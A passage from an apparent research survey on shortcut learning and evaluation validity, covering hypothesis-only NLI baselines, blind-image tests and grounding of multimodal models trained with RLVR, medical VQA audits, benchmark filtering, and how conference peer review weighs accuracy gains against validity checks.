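Hypothesis-only baselines can mislead. A dataset can pass the test and still contain shortcuts, and a model trained on a dataset that fails it can still use the premise.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrated the first problem by hiding a code in SNLI. They put one letter in the premise and another in the hypothesis. A with B meant entailment, A with F meant contradiction, and A with D meant neutral. Each letter appeared equally often with all three labels, so one letter alone did not reveal the label. In the most extreme version, no model that saw only one sentence could do better than chance, but a model that saw both could get every answer right without understanding either sentence.

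They then looked for a natural example in SNLI, where a hypothesis-only version of BERT scored 70.1%. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%, solving about 15% of the examples that had seemed hard. For "The young boy is crying", the extra word was "camera", and the model switched correctly from entailment to contradiction. In the training data, children near cameras were usually smiling. The word is therefore weak evidence that the boy isn't crying, but relying on it is not the same as reading the premise.

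*Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of such methods, adds that even when a partial-input baseline succeeds, the result doesn't show which clue it used. Researchers still have to look for the words, lengths or grammatical mistakes responsible.

The other problem is what models do with the premise when they have it. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) chose SNLI examples that a simple model could solve, mostly from the hypothesis alone, and rewrote each premise by hand to change the correct label. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." The original premise contradicted this hypothesis because it described a girl walking an ox through a green field. In the new premise, the ox was carrying her through the Sahara.

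RoBERTa, trained on ordinary SNLI, had an accuracy of about 73% on the edited examples, averaged over the six possible label changes, compared with 91% on the ordinary test. It scored between 76% and 90% on five of the changes, but 42% on the change from neutral to entailment.

Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong partial-input baseline is a warning, but not proof, that models are ignoring the premise. Their results justify that conclusion, but the paper's title slightly overstates them. RoBERTa still got more than a quarter of the edited examples wrong and sometimes remained confident in its original answer.

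### Swapping in a random premise

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, found that models' attentiveness to the premise depends on the dataset. They replaced each premise with a random one from another example. Two unrelated sentences should be labeled "neutral", so a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should change its answer. They defined attentiveness as the share of cases in which it did.

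Models trained on RTE, a dataset with few hypothesis-only clues, scored 97% to 100% on attentiveness, while those trained on MultiNLI scored 47% to 82%. DeBERTa-large, which had 91.3% accuracy on MultiNLI, changed its answer only 68.6% of the time, so in nearly a third of cases it still predicted a definite relation between two unrelated sentences. But on three reading-comprehension datasets with strong partial-input clues, models scored over 95%. A strong partial-input baseline was therefore a poor guide to whether models used the full input.

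Elazar and colleagues also tested GPT-3, which can learn a task from a few examples in its instructions. As they added examples from MultiNLI, its accuracy rose but its attentiveness fell from 92.9% to 62.0%. Anyone who chose the number of examples by accuracy would have chosen the less attentive version.

For models trained in the usual way, a simple remedy was to add randomly paired sentences labeled "neutral" to the training data. This raised T5-large's attentiveness from 71.5% to 99.7%, and its accuracy stayed at 89.3%. With GPT-3, a similar change raised attentiveness by about ten points but lowered accuracy by eleven.

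However, the 99.7% score doesn't show near-perfect reasoning. Random sentences usually share few words, so a model that follows the lexical overlap rule would also pass this test and then fail HANS. Elazar and colleagues make this point and recommend reporting attentiveness alongside accuracy.

SNLI was left out because many of its captions describe similar scenes. If a caption describes a man at a chalkboard and the hypothesis describes a person hiking, the two are treated as the same person under SNLI's conventions, so the pair is a contradiction. In a sample of 50 random pairs, only 70% were neutral.

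### Old failures and newer models

Evidence of shortcuts can also go out of date. Bowman, who helped create SNLI and co-authored Gururangan and colleagues' study, warns against "underclaiming", or describing current systems as less capable than they are.

Bowman's main example is a 2017 study that fooled question-answering models by adding misleading text to the passages they read. The best model's score fell from 81 to 39 on a 100-point scale. By 2019, a newer model's score fell only from 89 to 69, yet researchers continued to cite the 2017 result as a fact about current systems. Bowman also sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed pretrained models. Five studied only BERT, which dates from 2018, and none studied a model released after summer 2019.

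He accepts that careful analysis takes time, and that the failures were real when researchers found them. But he objects to comparing the weaknesses of old models with the successes of new ones. On one test of common sense in SuperGLUE, the older BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%. He also worries that exaggerated criticism will make researchers less credible when they warn about real harms, because a company that can see its system working has little reason to believe claims that it fails.

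The warning also applies to the evidence in this section. BERT, a model from 2018, had near-zero scores on HANS, but those scores don't show how a model from 2026 would do. The flaws in SNLI and MultiNLI are in the data, so they will remain however good models become.

### Artifacts in data written by language models

Researchers now often use language models for writing they used to pay crowd workers to do. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave three models the instructions SNLI's workers had received and a third of SNLI's training premises. They then trained a BERT-based hypothesis-only classifier on each new dataset.

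| Who wrote the hypotheses | Hypothesis-only accuracy | Labels that the researchers agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (SNLI) | 72% | 92.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 83.7% |
| Llama-2 70B | 91% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 94.3% |

GPT-4 wrote the most accurate examples and also the most predictable ones. A person checking its sentences one at a time would have found little wrong with them, but across the whole set, the phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs in more than 10,000 contradictions. Some other words that gave away the label came from the instructions. Correct labels therefore don't prevent artifacts, though a careful team might get different figures today, because these models are now old and the researchers deliberately used their output without filtering it.

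Similar problems have turned up in benchmarks for AI agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps. Some of these benchmarks ask a model to find the step where a failed attempt went wrong. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) uses data from five benchmarks to test rules that pick a step based only on its position. In one of them, τ-bench, replaying the attempts confirmed a decisive step for only 11.1% of failures. The labels for the rest followed a convention. When most labels come from this convention, they nearly all mark the moment the agent gave up, so a program can match almost all of them by picking the last step every time. For failures with a confirmed decisive step, position was almost no help in finding it.

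*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tests whether models use such shortcuts by moving one clue in the record of a failed attempt and leaving the error where it was. If the model changes its answer, the clue must be the reason, because nothing else in the record is different.

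## Do multimodal models tuned for accuracy learn to use images?

Researchers built the early VQA models for one dataset at a time. Developers now usually start from a large language model, which has already learned facts, arithmetic and much about how people phrase questions, and adapt it to accept images. That knowledge gives the model more ways to answer without using the image. Developers also often train it further with a reward that depends on the final answer, so accuracy now directly affects how the model is trained as well as how it is ranked.

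### How the training works

A typical multimodal model has a vision encoder, which turns a picture into numerical codes called visual tokens, and a small connecting network, which converts these tokens into a form the language model can process. The language model then generates a response from the visual tokens and the question. Multimodal adaptation is the further training of a pretrained model on tasks that combine images and text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it generates its own responses, and a program rewards those whose final answers it can confirm.

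Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, used this reward in several experiments:

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\text{answer correct}] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\text{format correct}]$$

Each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The format is correct if the response contains exactly one answer between the required markers. For each picture and question, the model writes a group of responses, and an algorithm called GRPO compares each reward with the others in the group:

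$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose a model writes five responses in the right format and two of them are correct. The rewards are 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, so the advantage, $A_i$, is about +1.2 for the correct responses and −0.8 for the others. Training then makes every word of the correct responses more likely and every word of the others less likely. If all five are correct or all five are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

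Neither formula includes the image, so a response that reads the image properly earns the same reward as one that guesses from the wording of the question, as long as their answers match.

### Training on blank pictures

If RLVR raises accuracy by teaching a model to read pictures, training without pictures should raise it very little. Ye and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, in versions with about 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. They trained the 3B version for 100 steps on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, and rewarded only correct answers. Some copies of the model trained with the real diagrams, while others received a written caption, a plain grey canvas, or no picture. All the copies then took the same test of 601 new problems, on which the 3B model had scored 17.5% before this training.

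| Training input | Gain when tested with real diagrams | Share of the real-diagram gain | Gain when tested without diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real diagrams | 23.8 points | 100% | 3.6 points |
| Captions | 17.1 points | 72% | 3.7 points |
| No picture | 13.7 points | 57% | 4.4 points |
| Grey canvas | 12.5 points | 52% | 3.2 points |

The 7B model's accuracy rose from 23.5% to 48.3% after training with real diagrams and to 42.8% after training with grey canvases, so grey canvases were enough to produce 78% of the gain. The 78% estimate comes from one training run of each kind and has a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 92%.

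Learning to state answers clearly can't explain most of the gain. The original 3B model gave no usable answer to 104 of the 601 problems, but on the other 497, training on grey canvases still produced 51% of the gain. The model may have got better at geometry, because these problems require calculation as well as reading a diagram, and practice at calculation is a legitimate way to improve. The experiment therefore shows that a rise in accuracy on a visual benchmark can be a poor measure of how well a model has learned to interpret images, though it doesn't show that the gains are fake.

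The last column of the table shows that even the models trained on grey canvases needed the diagrams at test time, and without them did little better than the original. Removing the diagrams at test time would have shown, correctly, that every version depended on them, but only the blank training runs revealed how little of the improvement came from training on the diagrams.

### Pair accuracy

To measure grounding more directly, Ye and colleagues used counterfactual pairs. Their score, pair accuracy, is

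$$\text{PairAcc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} C_{j,a}\,C_{j,b}$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs, $a$ and $b$ are the two pictures in a pair, and $C$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A pair therefore counts only if both answers are correct.

A blind model that always gives its most likely answer must score zero, because it gives the same answer for both pictures and the correct answers differ. One that guessed at random would do only slightly better, getting about one pair in 196 right if there were 14 possible answers.

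The main grounding test had 600 pairs of coordinate plots and asked for a coordinate of a named point. The original 3B model had a pair accuracy of 45.5%. Training on geometry with real diagrams raised this by 1.8 points, which was not a statistically significant change, and training with grey canvases lowered it by 2.8. On another test, where a mark showed which value to read, training with real diagrams added 14.3 points and training with grey canvases added 13.8. A model can't learn to read plots from grey canvases, so training with them probably drew out a skill the model already had.

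### When more training made grounding worse

In two longer runs, Ye and colleagues trained the 3B model, including its vision encoder, for 400 steps with real diagrams throughout.

| Training steps | Geometry accuracy, two runs | Pair accuracy on coordinate plots, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5% | 45.5% |
| 100 | 43.1% and 42.8% | 47.7% and 46.5% |
| 200 | 48.3% and 49.6% | 45.0% and 44.7% |
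| 400 | 43.6% and 45.3% | 40.7% and 41.3% |

By the end of training, the model did much better on the benchmark than the original model but was worse at locating a named point. Ye and colleagues call this "grounding corrosion". They changed several settings at once in these runs, including the training length, the reward and the selection of problems, so the cause is unknown.

The benchmark score peaked at around step 200, when pair accuracy was still within a point of its starting value, so developers who kept the highest-scoring version would have avoided most of the damage. But they would not have learned from the score why stopping mattered, because at step 400 it was still more than 25 points above the original model's.

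Larger models may behave differently. When the 7B model trained on real diagrams for 100 steps, its pair accuracy rose by 3.5 points on the coordinate test and 3.8 on a newly generated copy, both statistically significant gains. When it trained on grey canvases instead, the gains were 1.2 and 1.3 points, which could be chance. Ordinary training for accuracy therefore improved grounding slightly at this size, but there was only one run of each kind.

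### Questions that can't be answered blind

Ye and colleagues argue that the remedy is to train on questions nobody could answer without the picture, so that rewarding correct answers also rewards using the picture. They wrote a program that draws labelled points on a grid and asks questions such as "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" In one picture, the lowest point is K8, at (−1, −1). In the paired picture, K8 has moved to (6, −1), so the answer changes from −1 to 6. The question doesn't name K8, so the model has to find the point before it can read the coordinate.

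They first checked that the questions worked as intended. Without pictures, the original 7B model was right in only 133 of 46,080 attempts. With pictures, it got most of the questions right on some attempts and wrong on others. This mix matters because GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all have the same result.

The model trained on pictures with 8 or 12 points, and the main test used new pictures with 20. It found the target and read the coordinate correctly 42.5% of the time before training, 74.0% after 30 steps and 87.5% after 100. With grey canvases in place of the test pictures, it scored zero. A copy trained on grey canvases for 30 steps scored 38.5% on the real test pictures, slightly below the 42.5% scored before training.

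This last comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because without pictures the model almost never got an answer right, so it earned almost no reward for correctness and had little to learn from. A better control kept the pictures and added a caption from which the model could work out the answers. The versions with and without captions both earned nearly the full reward. But when tested with pictures alone, the version trained with captions had gained only 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 for the other. The pictures, questions and reward were the same, so adding an easier way to find the answers cut the gain by nearly two thirds.

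The new skill carried over to the older coordinate test, where pair accuracy rose from 76.8% to 94.8%, but scores on marked plots and tables changed by at most 5.3 points. Ye and colleagues did not try the method on photographs, where it is much harder to be sure that a question requires the picture.

The training also had a cost. In shorter runs of 30 steps, they mixed the new questions with ordinary visual questions in different proportions.

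| Share of new questions in training | Change in target-finding | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | – | 50.9% |
| None | −1.0 points | 54.8% |
| One third | +27.5 points | 51.9% |
| All | +33.0 points | 41.9% |

A team choosing by ordinary accuracy would have picked the version that had learned nothing about finding targets. The one-third mixture looks like a good compromise because it achieved most of the gain and did no harm compared with the original model. It would still have lost about three points on a leaderboard. Each row after the first comes from a single run.

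### Medical models with the wrong picture

The same problem matters in medicine, where a doctor would want to know whether a model had read the scan. Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy: Evaluating Visual Grounding in Multimodal Medical Reasoning*, compared the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B with two versions that other researchers had trained by RLVR. One was trained on medical questions without images, and the other on PMC-VQA, a set of medical questions with images. They tested each model on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, giving it each question with the right image, with a blank grey image, and with an image from a different question.

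The image-trained model had the highest average accuracy over the four benchmarks, at 58.8%, compared with 56.5% for the original and 56.2% for the text-trained model. But when given the wrong image, it changed its answer for only 39.8% of questions, while the original changed its answer for 48.2%.

| Benchmark and model | Right image | Blank image | Wrong image | Answers that changed with the wrong image |
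|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMC-VQA, original | 50% | 29% | 25% | 63% |
| PMC-VQA, image-trained | 57% | 48% | 44% | 55% |
| VQA-RAD, original | 54% | 44% | 45% | 43% |
| VQA-RAD, text-trained | 63% | 51% | 49% | 42% |
| VQA-RAD, image-trained | 63% | 44% | 46% | 29% |

The most worrying results are for PMC-VQA, where training on images raised accuracy by 7 points with the right image and by 19 points with a blank or wrong one. The model seems to have learned mostly about the dataset's questions and answers.

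The claims about unchanged answers are weaker, because a model can use an image and still give the same answer when the image changes. If the question is whether the liver looks normal, a model that examines both scans carefully will say "yes" twice if both livers are normal. Zafar and colleagues write that 60.2% of the image-trained model's answers "ignore image content entirely", but their evidence is only that those answers stayed the same when the image changed.

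On VQA-RAD, the image-trained model changed only 29 answers out of 100, but its accuracy fell by 17 points, so most of those changes turned a right answer into a wrong one. The original model changed 43 answers and lost only 9 points. Many of its changes left its accuracy unchanged or improved it, so they may have been little more than noise. The image-trained model could therefore be the better grounded of the two on this benchmark.

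The samples are also small. With 100 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about five points. On PathVQA, a set of questions about microscope slides, the text-trained model scored 65% with the wrong image and 56% with the right one. This is the study's most striking result, but it may be chance, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from 21 points worse with the right image to 5 points better.

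### Correcting for chance

Studies often report how much of a model's accuracy survives without the picture, by dividing its blind accuracy by its normal accuracy. On multiple-choice questions, this ratio gives the model credit for lucky guesses. Ye and colleagues subtract the accuracy expected from guessing, $c$, from both numbers:

$$\rho_{\text{blind}} = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c}$$

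For questions with $k$ options, $c$ is the average of $1/k$ over the questions. For free-form answers, they set $c$ to zero. Their results for the original 3B model show that the correction can completely change the conclusion.

| Multiple-choice questions from | With image | Blind | Chance | Raw ratio | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 49.3% | 40.9% | 37.7% | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| MathVerse | 46.5% | 39.4% | 26.0% | 0.85 | 0.66 |
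| MMMU | 50.6% | 41.3% | 26.3% | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| MathVista | 72.5% | 51.2% | 33.2% | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| MMVP | 66.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| MMStar | 55.4% | 26.1% | 26.9% | 0.47 | −0.03 |

The raw ratio of accuracy without the image to accuracy with it is almost the same on BLINK and MathVerse. After correcting for chance, the model without the image keeps about a quarter of its advantage over guessing on BLINK and about two thirds on MathVerse. On MMVP, where the raw ratio is 0.76, the model does no better than chance without the image.

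The corrected ratio is almost meaningless when a model does only slightly better than chance with the image, because the formula then divides by a very small number. For one model, InternVL3-9B, it came out at −2.4, with an interval from −18 to 6.5. Even BLINK's 0.27 could plausibly be anything from 0.09 to 0.45. The ratio also depends on the chance level assumed. HallusionBench, which has yes/no questions, gets 0.79 if chance is zero and −0.26 if it is 50%. Still, on multiple-choice questions, a raw ratio overstates how well a model does without the image, most of all when there are few options.

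### Describing pictures that aren't there

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), the best-known recent study of blind accuracy, used raw ratios. It asked leading commercial models questions about images without supplying the images. The first test put 200 open-ended questions, such as what a licence plate said, to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, each model described details of the missing image with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate, "BYR 3342", and a count of exactly 98 people in a crowd.

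A common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the failure rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. The failures were less common in the companies' own chat apps than through programming interfaces. Medical questions often produced serious diagnoses. If a patient's photograph failed to upload, such a model might report a melanoma instead of asking for the picture.

Asadi and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six popular benchmarks, with and without the images or videos. Without them, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. These ratios are not corrected for guessing, although most of the questions were multiple-choice. On MMMU-Pro, for example, GPT-5.1 answered 47.9% of 1,730 questions correctly without images and 76.0% with them, a ratio of 63%. Each question had four options, so chance is 25%, and subtracting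 that from both scores lowers the ratio to about 45%. That is still high for a test of visual understanding, but more than half of the model's advantage over guessing depended on the images.

How researchers run a blind test also affects the result. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks than when they left the image out without saying so. They suggest that a model behaving as if it had the image uses patterns that it doesn't use when told to guess. Whatever the reason, benchmark designers who ask a model to guess in order to filter out questions that can be answered without the image will miss some of them.

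They also trained a 3B version of Qwen2.5, a small language model that cannot process images. The training data was 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark of chest X-ray questions, without the X-rays. On a held-out test set, the model beat every leading multimodal model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote convincing explanations of what the X-rays showed.

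This is strong evidence that many of the benchmark's answers can be inferred from its questions, but not that the leading models got their answers that way. The small model was trained on 100,000 of the benchmark's own questions, an advantage the radiologists presumably lacked. A trained blind model had the same advantage in the early VQA experiments, where it beat people who couldn't see the picture. Asadi and colleagues conclude that accuracy and reasoning traces can't show whether a model used an image, not that models never use images. All the commercial models they tested date from 2025, so the rates may not hold for current models.

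Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Mirage Probes* that a model may sometimes answer from the text without forming any idea of the picture, and at other times build a false picture internally and answer from that. They looked for signs of this in two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL, by training simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. Although the model had the image every time, the classifiers could often distinguish responses that resembled the answers it gave without the image from other responses. The classifiers did best on radiology questions, which give few clues in the text.

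If the distinction is right, removing clues from the questions would help only with the first kind of failure. But Ben-Levi and colleagues present the distinction as a hypothesis. They also could not be certain which responses ignored the image, so they used responses that gave the same answer in similar words with and without it, which they acknowledge is only a proxy.

### Audits of common benchmarks

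*MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gave five newer models 23,250 questions from 18 popular benchmarks without the images. They included Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a version of Qwen3.6, and each answered every question eight times. The researchers discarded a question if the models were right more than half of the time on average, or more than 80% of the time for yes/no questions. This removed 9,465 questions, or 40.7% of the total. On AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams, the models were right 66.7% of the time without the diagrams.

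Some of the discarded questions probably do require the image. Five language models will guess that a banana is yellow, as most people would, but only the picture can confirm it. Public test questions may also have been in the models' training data. Lucky guessing can't account for many of the removals, though, because these thresholds are well above chance on most formats.

Yuan and colleagues then removed questions with faulty labels and questions that nearly every model could answer with the image, which left 7,262. The average score of 27 models fell by 20.3%, but their order barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between the old and new scores (1 would mean the same order). MCB and its rivals had also kept their order when researchers rebalanced the VQA dataset. Individual models can still swap places, as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did on two of three benchmarks that Asadi and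 colleagues filtered by a stricter rule. But the questions that models can answer without the image mostly seem to inflate all models' scores by similar amounts, so leaving them in does little harm when the goal is only to rank models.

A benchmark can require an image but very little of the visual information in it. POPE asks whether a particular object is in a photograph. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) found that seven open models scored close to chance on POPE without the image. But randomly deleting three quarters of the visual tokens lowered the scores of Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B by only about three points.

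They then blacked out the object. The models had said "yes" for 93% to 99% of the photographs that contained the object, and they still said "yes" 67% to 94% of the time after it was covered. This test is too lenient, because the outline of the black patch is a fairly good clue to what was there. When they hid the outline by covering a whole rectangle around the object, the range fell to 44% to 84%.

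In a stricter version, an image generator replaced the object with something unrelated, so the right answer was always "no". Six models still answered "yes" between 27% and 63% of the time. The models clearly used the photographs, but often only to recognise the kind of scene and infer what it usually contains.

### Training on near-miss answers

Supervised fine-tuning also raises the question of what a gain in accuracy means. One popular method trains a model on hard negatives, which are wrong answers that differ from the correct answer in a single detail, such as "left of" instead of "right of". *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Chodavarapu, 2026) tests this method on three open models using a new set of 2,860 questions, with more controls than such studies usually include.

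The first control, a grey image, exposed a flaw in the questions. One type asked which statement correctly described two objects, such as a man and his trousers, and offered wrong options such as "the pants are wearing the man". Six models answered 66% to 95% of a larger set of these questions correctly without the image, compared with 33% by chance. With one wording of the prompt, all six did better without the image than with it.

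The original version of the training method was meant to teach the model to prefer right answers, but another check found that 97% of the positions the method scored were placeholders for the image. That version made two of the models worse, and in one case accuracy on counting questions fell from 63.1% to 12.6%.

After Chodavarapu corrected this, training improved accuracy on spatial questions from a separate benchmark, CV-Bench, by 3.2 points for LLaVA-1.5, 23.1 for LLaVA-NeXT and 6.0 for Idefics2. To test whether the models had learned about space or just got used to the format, Chodavarapu trained copies on only the other types of question. These gained 0, 3.3 and 2.3 points, so most of the improvement required spatial examples. For LLaVA-NeXT, about two thirds of the improvement appeared even on spatial words that had occurred only in wrong options during training.

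This is reasonably good evidence that LLaVA-NeXT learned a real but narrow skill. On true/false statements about spatial relations, its gain shrank to about three points at most, and the other two models didn't improve. With the answer options in the benchmark's own order, LLaVA-1.5's gain looked twice as large as it was and Idefics2's didn't show up, because each model tended to choose a particular position when uncertain. An accuracy score in the standard format would have ranked these results wrongly.

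### Rewarding the use of the picture

Several groups have tried to add grounding to the reward. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) describes a two-stage method. The first stage trains a special token to direct its attention to the parts of the picture that matter. The second compares the model's predictions with and without those parts covered. If covering them makes a word in the response much less or more predictable, the model must have been using the picture at that point. The model gets an extra reward if its final answer is correct and it attends to the picture more than twice as much at those points as elsewhere.

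On the 7B version of Qwen2.5-VL, the method raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks to 51.3%, compared with 47.9% for ordinary GRPO. The researchers also tested grounding with DynaMath, where a model gets credit for a problem only if it solves all ten visual variants, like a larger version of pair accuracy. The original model scored 20.4%, rising to 22.2% with ordinary GRPO and 26.8% with the method.

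In another test, a second AI model listed the visual facts needed for each geometry problem and judged whether the responses stated them and then used them. The original model correctly stated 65.2% of the needed facts and used 63.3% of those. The trained model correctly stated fewer, 61.3%, but used a larger share of them, 66.7%. Both models therefore stated and used about 41% of all the needed facts. The trained model was much more accurate and wrote shorter responses, so it may have used fewer words on facts it didn't need. The DynaMath result is better evidence that its grounding improved.

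Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, address the problem that GRPO treats every word of a response alike. They trained a separate model, Perceval, to find phrases that contradict the picture. During training, the words in those phrases get a lower advantage:

$$A'_{i,t} = A_i - \alpha\, m_{i,t}\, |A_i|$$

Here $m_{i,t}$ is 1 if word $t$ of response $i$ belongs to a flagged phrase and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the words in a flagged phrase get +0.6 if the response has an advantage of +1.2, and −1.2 if it has an advantage of −0.8. An invented description therefore no longer gets full credit when the answer is correct.

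The main results are benchmark accuracies. The 3B model gained about four percentage points over ordinary GRPO on finding small objects in large photographs and about one point on other perception tests. These scores are better evidence about vision than most, because the tests include MMStar, on which the 3B model in Ye and colleagues' audit did no better than chance without the image. But they don't show whether the penalty achieves its aim of reducing the model's false claims about pictures.

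In *Be Faithful When Response*, Gao, Lee and colleagues (2026) leave a wider gap between the claim and the test. Before reinforcement learning, they train a small model on up to 60,000 reasoning traces selected for being faithful to the picture. They kept a trace only if deleting a single step could turn the right answer into a wrong one and a second model gave the trace full marks for grounding. Average accuracy on five benchmarks after reinforcement learning rose from 71.1% to about 79.4%. Gao and colleagues report that the method "reduces visually unsupported reasoning", but they tested grounding only in the training data. Their results for the trained model consist of accuracy and reward curves, and the reward depends on answers.

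## Do reviewers reward accuracy gains over validity checks?

Machine learning researchers publish much of their work at yearly conferences, where a few volunteers review each paper and recommend whether to accept it. If those reviewers accept a gain in accuracy as enough evidence for a claim about grounding, authors have little reason to run a blind baseline.

### How a conference judges a paper

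Authors submit a paper without their names on it. Several reviewers score it and write reports, and the authors reply. The reviewers then discuss the paper with an area chair, a more senior researcher who recommends a decision. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine learning conferences, gave reviewers four weeks to write their reports and authors five days to prepare a reply. In five days, authors can test a trained model on blank pictures, but they often don't have time to train a new one without pictures.

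Reviewers also have too many papers to read. ACL Rolling Review (ARR), which organises reviewing for the main language technology conferences, received about 17,000 submissions in May 2026. It calls this a "reviewing crisis" because submissions are growing much faster than the number of people who can review them (ACL Rolling Review, 2026).

Rogers and Augenstein (2020), in *What Can We Do to Improve Peer Review in NLP?*, argue that reviewing would be hard even if reviewers had more time. Reviewers are supposed to rank all the submissions so that the conference can accept roughly the best quarter. Papers near the cut-off differ very little in merit and have different kinds of faults. One may have an incomplete evaluation, while another applies only to a narrow problem.

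In 2014, NeurIPS sent a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. One committee rejected 57% of the papers that the other accepted. Rogers and Augenstein overstate the disagreement by reporting that the committees disagreed on 57% of all the papers they both reviewed.

Rogers and Augenstein think reviewers ask whether a paper beats the state of the art because that is easier to answer than how good the paper is. People often make this kind of substitution without noticing. A reviewer can answer the easier question by glancing at a table of results, but finding out whether a model used the picture takes an experiment. ACL Rolling Review does not require reviewers to run code, so if the authors have not done the experiment, a reviewer can only ask for it.

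Rogers and Augenstein list other rules of thumb that could count against research on validity. Reviewers tend to mark down methods that look too simple, papers whose main contribution is a dataset, and new ideas with no leaderboard to compare them on. Partial-input baselines are simple, and many validity studies consist of a new test set. But major conferences accepted many of these studies, including the HANS paper and the study of annotation artifacts by Gururangan and colleagues. So reviewers are willing to reward a validity check when it is a paper's main contribution, but these acceptances don't show whether they expect one from a paper that proposes a new method.

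The list comes mostly from experience. Rogers and Augenstein did not measure how often reviewers relied on each rule.

### Weak reasons in real reviews

In 2021, ARR added a warning against these rules of thumb to its reviewer guidelines. In *LazyReview*, Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for them in real reviews. They use "lazy thinking" to describe the habit of dismissing a paper on superficial grounds without supporting evidence.

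The dataset draws on 684 ARR reviews of 476 papers from 2022. GPT-4 searched the weaknesses section of each review and extracted 1,776 passages that might contain a weak reason for criticizing the paper. In a sample of 100 passages, about a quarter turned out to be reasonable criticism, so the labels had to include "none" for these.

Two doctoral students with reviewing experience then labelled the passages, and a more senior researcher settled their disagreements. To measure how well the students agreed, Purkayastha and colleagues used Cohen's kappa:

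$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

$p_o$ is the share of passages on which the two people agreed, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. If they agreed on 60% and chance would have produced 20%, kappa would be 0.5. Their actual kappa was only 0.31 when they used ARR's own descriptions of the weak reasons. Fuller descriptions raised it to 0.38, and it reached 0.52 on a new set of passages when each reason came with an example. Even experienced reviewers therefore found it hard to decide which rule a sentence had broken. The students then labeled 500 passages, and a language model trained on those labels classified the other 1,276.

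The most common weak reason for criticising a paper in this sample was a demand for extra experiments without proper justification. Complaints about novelty came next, followed by complaints about language errors. Failure to beat the state of the art was not among the top three. Improved results also didn't protect a paper from other weak criticism. One reviewer conceded that a method improved results but objected that the paper was "not an eye-opener".

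Complaints about missing records were more frequent among the passages that the language model labelled. Purkayastha and colleagues suggest that this is because fast progress in the field makes records go out of date quickly, but that is doubtful, since both sets of passages came from the same 2022 reviews. The difference may instead come from the way the model labels passages, because it agreed only moderately with a person on 100 of them (kappa 0.56).

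A more important limitation of LazyReview as evidence of what reviewers reward is that it covers only the weaknesses they listed. A reviewer impressed by a record result would have said so under strengths, which the dataset leaves out. Its label for extra experiments covers any kind of experiment, so it doesn't separate requests for another leaderboard from requests for a blind baseline.

Purkayastha and colleagues also tested whether guidance improves reviews. Two doctoral students rewrote 50 reviews using ARR's guidelines. Two others rewrote the same reviews using the guidelines and the labels, which marked the weak passages. Judges then compared the versions in pairs.

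| Share of comparisons won by reviews rewritten with labels | Against the original reviews | Against reviews rewritten with guidelines only |
|---|---|---|
| More constructive | 85% | 70% |
| Better justified | 85% | 70% |
| Closer to the guidelines | 90% | 75% |

The last row is the least surprising, because the labels showed the students where a review had broken the guidelines. The other two rows suggest that specific feedback helps more than general rules. But the students were repairing other people's reviews, which is easier than noticing a weak reason in one's own. The experiment also didn't test whether better-written reviews would have changed scores or decisions.

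### Criteria distilled from past reviews

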